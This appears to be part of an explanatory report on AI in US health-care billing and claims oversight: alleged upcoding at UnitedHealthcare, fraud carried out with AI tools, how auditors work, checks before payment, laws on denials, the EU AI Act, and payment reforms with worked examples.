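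In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company*, the state's attorney general alleges that nurses copied text between patients and that managers encouraged higher levels. Of the assessments that led to the highest level, 99.3 percent listed visiting nurses seven days a week. For 89 percent of those, the claims data showed no nursing visit in the preceding week.

The insurer had a team to check the nurses' assessments. It estimated that each reviewer could accurately check five or six a day, but in August 2019 it allegedly assigned each of them 17. From June 2022, the team allegedly passed on about half of the assessments without any review. A hospital could weaken the human check on AI coding in the same way.

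The suit also resembles the ignored hospital audit. The insurer allegedly learned from internal reviews that it had placed many members at too high a level. It lowered their levels from then on but did not tell MassHealth about the earlier overpayments or return them.

The attorney general blames nurses' workloads, training and management, not AI. The allegations are unproven, and UnitedHealthcare calls the suit "meritless" (GBH, 2026). The amount is uncertain. The state claims more than $100 million, but one calculation in the complaint implies about $1.2 billion if members who had no nursing visits belonged at the lowest level.

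### Fraud that uses AI

Criminals can use AI to fake a patient's consent, a visit or a whole claim. Amador Medina and colleagues showed that ChatGPT can easily fill in a standard Medicare claim form with made-up data. They also report that foreign fraudsters generated fake recordings of Medicare members agreeing to services. The recordings were part of a group of telemedicine and genetic testing cases involving $1.17 billion in claims, but the share that depended on AI is unknown.

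In August 2025 the Justice Department announced what Amador Medina and colleagues call its first health-care AI fraud enforcement action. Troy Health, a Medicare Advantage insurer, admitted using its AI platform to enrol people without their consent, including more than 300 in one day. The fraud was in enrolment rather than billing codes, but billing carries a similar risk because software lets a few people repeat a false transaction hundreds of times before anyone complains.

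Stolen data makes it easier to submit fraudulent claims. The 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a company that processes claims, exposed records on 192.7 million people. A fraudster with a real member's name, birth date and insurance details can send a claim that passes an ordinary coverage check.

### How outside auditors check claims

In traditional Medicare, regional contractors pay most claims without reading the medical record, but they can ask for it before or after payment. Recovery auditors search paid claims for errors and earn a share of the overpayments they recover and the underpayments they find. Another contractor reviews a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much Medicare pays improperly.

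These reviewers compare the claim with the record, so they too can miss a scribe's errors. A visit that once failed an audit because the note had too little detail may now pass because the note is longer. The audited error rate would fall whether the scribe had recorded what happened or made it up. In July 2026, GAO asked how federal agencies and insurers could oversee these tools adequately, but did not answer the question.

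To audit a Medicare Advantage plan, CMS takes a sample of its members and asks for medical records that support the diagnoses behind their risk scores. In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all eligible plans each year, about 550 instead of about 60. It also planned to increase its coding staff from 40 to about 2,000 and to use software that flags unsupported diagnoses for coders to check. If such software looks only for unsupported diagnoses, it will miss conditions that the plan should have reported, which is the opposite bias to that of a hospital's tool.

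How much a plan repays depends on whether CMS can project the errors in a sample onto all the plan's members. Suppose auditors check 200 members and find $20,000 in overpayments, an average of $100 each. The plan would repay $20,000 for the sample alone, but $5 million if CMS projected that average onto 50,000 similar members. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule that CMS relied on for its projections, which made it less certain how much the larger audits would recover.

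Hospitals argue that auditors should concentrate on insurers. Citing a 2025 MedPAC report, the American Hospital Association says upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. But MedPAC measured coding intensity, which also includes diagnoses that members really have.

### Checking claims before payment

Most audits happen after the money has gone out, an approach known as "pay and chase". Amador Medina and colleagues, all at Stanford, propose stopping suspicious claims before payment with three layers of checks borrowed from banking:

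- Insurers would verify the identity of patients and of whoever sends the claim, for example with digital credentials and regular licence checks.
- Software would compare each claim with a machine-readable version of the insurer's contract and with rules about what is medically plausible.
- AI would score each claim for risk using past claims and links between clinics, patients and addresses, and people would review the riskiest.

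The proposal should work best against invented clinics and stolen identities. It would do less to stop upcoding, because a real hospital that exaggerates a real patient's illness would pass the identity check and might submit a plausible claim. Comparing claims with medical records could catch some upcoding.

The plausibility rules also need care, because a claim that looks implausible can be legitimate. Amador Medina and colleagues give an office visit on the same day as a hospital admission as an example of an implausible claim, but a doctor who finds a patient seriously ill in the clinic may send them straight to hospital.

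Even accurate software can delay many legitimate claims when fraud is rare. Suppose 1 percent of a million claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 legitimate ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged claims would be legitimate. Small practices could then wait weeks for money they need to pay staff.

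Amador Medina and colleagues want a person to review any decision that would interrupt care. They also propose quick appeals, exemptions for clinics with a good record, and a rule that patients do not have to pay while the insurer and hospital are in dispute. Nobody appears to have tested the full system they propose. Some of the evidence for it comes from bank cards, where chips cut counterfeit fraud by 76 percent at shops that adopted them but pushed criminals towards purchases without a physical card.

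### The rules on denials

Several US rules limit how insurers refuse care, but most predate today's AI tools or cover only some insurers.

| Rule | Main requirement | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | Plans must follow Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the individual patient. A qualified clinician must review medical denials. | How long the clinician spends, what the software shows them, and most payment cuts after care |
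| CMS-0057-F, the electronic prior authorization rule | Plans must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, and accept requests electronically by January 1, 2027. | Drugs, most employer plans, differences in medical criteria, and the accuracy of AI |
| California's SB 1120 and similar state laws | A licensed clinician, not software, must decide to deny care on medical grounds. | Medicare Advantage, employers that fund their own health plans, and most downcoding |

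In 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they could use algorithms to help make decisions but could not end a patient's care solely because software had predicted a shorter stay. It later proposed specific rules on AI but left them out of the final regulations for 2026. Plans therefore have no general federal duty to publish the error rates of their denial software.

CMS-0057-F applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace, according to PHTI. Its electronic connection will let a hospital find out whether a treatment needs approval, retrieve the insurer's form and receive the decision. The rule's time limits could put more pressure on human reviewers if insurers meet them by automating more work instead of hiring staff.

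Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested extending the electronic rules to commercial plans and requiring the companies that make medical record systems to build in the connection. They also want insurers to publish their medical policies in a form that software can read and to explain each denial with a clear next step. A more radical idea is to let hospitals skip prior authorization if they accept a lower price. That would remove the paperwork, but hospitals with little money might feel forced to keep the reviews because they couldn't afford the discount.

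California, Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska have passed laws that prevent an insurer from leaving a medical denial entirely to software. California's took effect in January 2025. Under these laws, a clinician may still agree with the software when it is wrong. Federal law also keeps states from applying such rules to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these employers cover most US workers with job-based insurance.

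Downcoding is even less regulated, because it usually cuts a payment after the patient has received care. Missouri's HB 1944 and Indiana's SB 173 would restrict insurers' use of AI to downcode claims. PHTI lists both as introduced in the 2026 session but does not report that either passed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include software that public bodies use to decide whether people qualify for essential services such as health care, and software that sets prices or assesses risk for private health insurance. If a German sickness fund used AI to recommend refusing treatment, that software would probably fall into the first category.

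A hospital's coding software is not on the list. A private insurer's tool for judging individual claims may not be either, since the insurance category covers only pricing and risk assessment. But software that a hospital uses to score how likely patients are to pay could come under a separate category for judging creditworthiness.

The EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to test them, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them. It specifically requires that those people can stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Even in full force, the Act would do little about upcoding.

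### Comparing the proposed reforms

PHTI and Dai and colleagues suggest several reforms, which would fix different problems.

| Reform | What it could fix | What it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI-assisted coding | Auditors could compare claims made with and without AI. | Insurers might cut every claim marked as AI-assisted. |
| Certification of tools | Hospitals could avoid software that fails basic tests. | Vendors could design for the test, and small ones might not afford it. |
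| Published, appealable downcoding criteria | Doctors could see and challenge the reason for a cut. | Hospitals could tune their AI to satisfy the criteria. |
| Spending targets | Regulators could spot rising costs early. | Hospitals with sicker patients could look wasteful. |
| Repricing visit levels and DRGs | Higher coding would no longer raise total spending as much. | Hospitals that had not raised their coding would lose money. |

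Disclosing AI use on claims would supply much of the evidence that the insurers' billing studies lack. Each claim would need to state whether AI wrote the note, suggested the code or released the claim by itself, and which version of the software was used. A simple "AI used" box would soon mean little, since most hospitals already have AI scribes.

Vendors could cheat on a certification test if they know its contents in advance. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, a maker of medical record software, agreed to pay $155 million after the Justice Department alleged that it had typed the 16 drug codes needed for a certification test directly into its software instead of programming it to look up any drug. A test for coding tools would therefore need fresh, secret cases. It should count codes that the patient's record doesn't support as well as codes the tool missed, and the vendor should repeat it after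 major updates.

Published downcoding criteria would help the rural clinic whose coding never changed, but only if an appeal cost less than the $40 it was trying to recover. Hospitals could respond by training their scribes to write whatever the criteria require. That is harmless if the extra detail is true, but insurers would need to check some recordings or other independent evidence to find out.

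If regulators use billing codes to adjust spending targets for how sick patients are, a hospital that codes more illness gets a higher target. Adjusting only for age and sex avoids this, but may make a hospital that specialises in cancer or heart failure look too expensive.

PHTI calls payment policy the strongest tool, and its workshop participants generally supported adjusting prices. The fiscal year 2026 prices for pneumonia show how an adjustment could work. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays and software moves 100 of them from the lowest-paid DRG to the highest.

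| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with no complicating diagnosis | 500 | 400 |
| Stays with an ordinary complicating diagnosis | 300 | 300 |
| Stays with a major complicating diagnosis | 200 | 300 |
| Total payment | $5,529,800 | $5,993,000 |

If nearly every hospital did the same, Medicare could cut all three prices by 7.7 percent to bring its spending back to the old level. Hospitals with the software would then earn what they earned before, minus its cost. A similar hospital that had not changed its coding would lose about $427,000.

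After Medicare introduced its current DRG system in fiscal year 2008, coded severity rose, and the government later cut hospital rates to recover the extra spending. In Medicare Advantage, the law requires CMS to reduce risk scores by at least 5.9 percent for all plans, including those that code less aggressively.

PHTI suggests a narrower payment cut for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding rises suddenly, and for DRGs where coding intensity has increased. Such a cut would also lower payments to a practice that had just corrected years of undercoding, and a vendor could avoid it by raising codes slowly. In the longer term, PHTI suggests revaluing the services, since a doctor whose scribe writes the note may do less work for the same visit.

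A random chart audit could help Medicare decide how much to cut prices. If independent reviewers found that 60 of the 100 added pneumonia diagnoses were correct, Medicare could take back only the cost of the other 40 by lowering prices about 3.1 percent instead of 7.7. The hospital without the software would still lose about $171,000, so Medicare would do better to recover the money from the hospitals that billed the 40 unsupported diagnoses.
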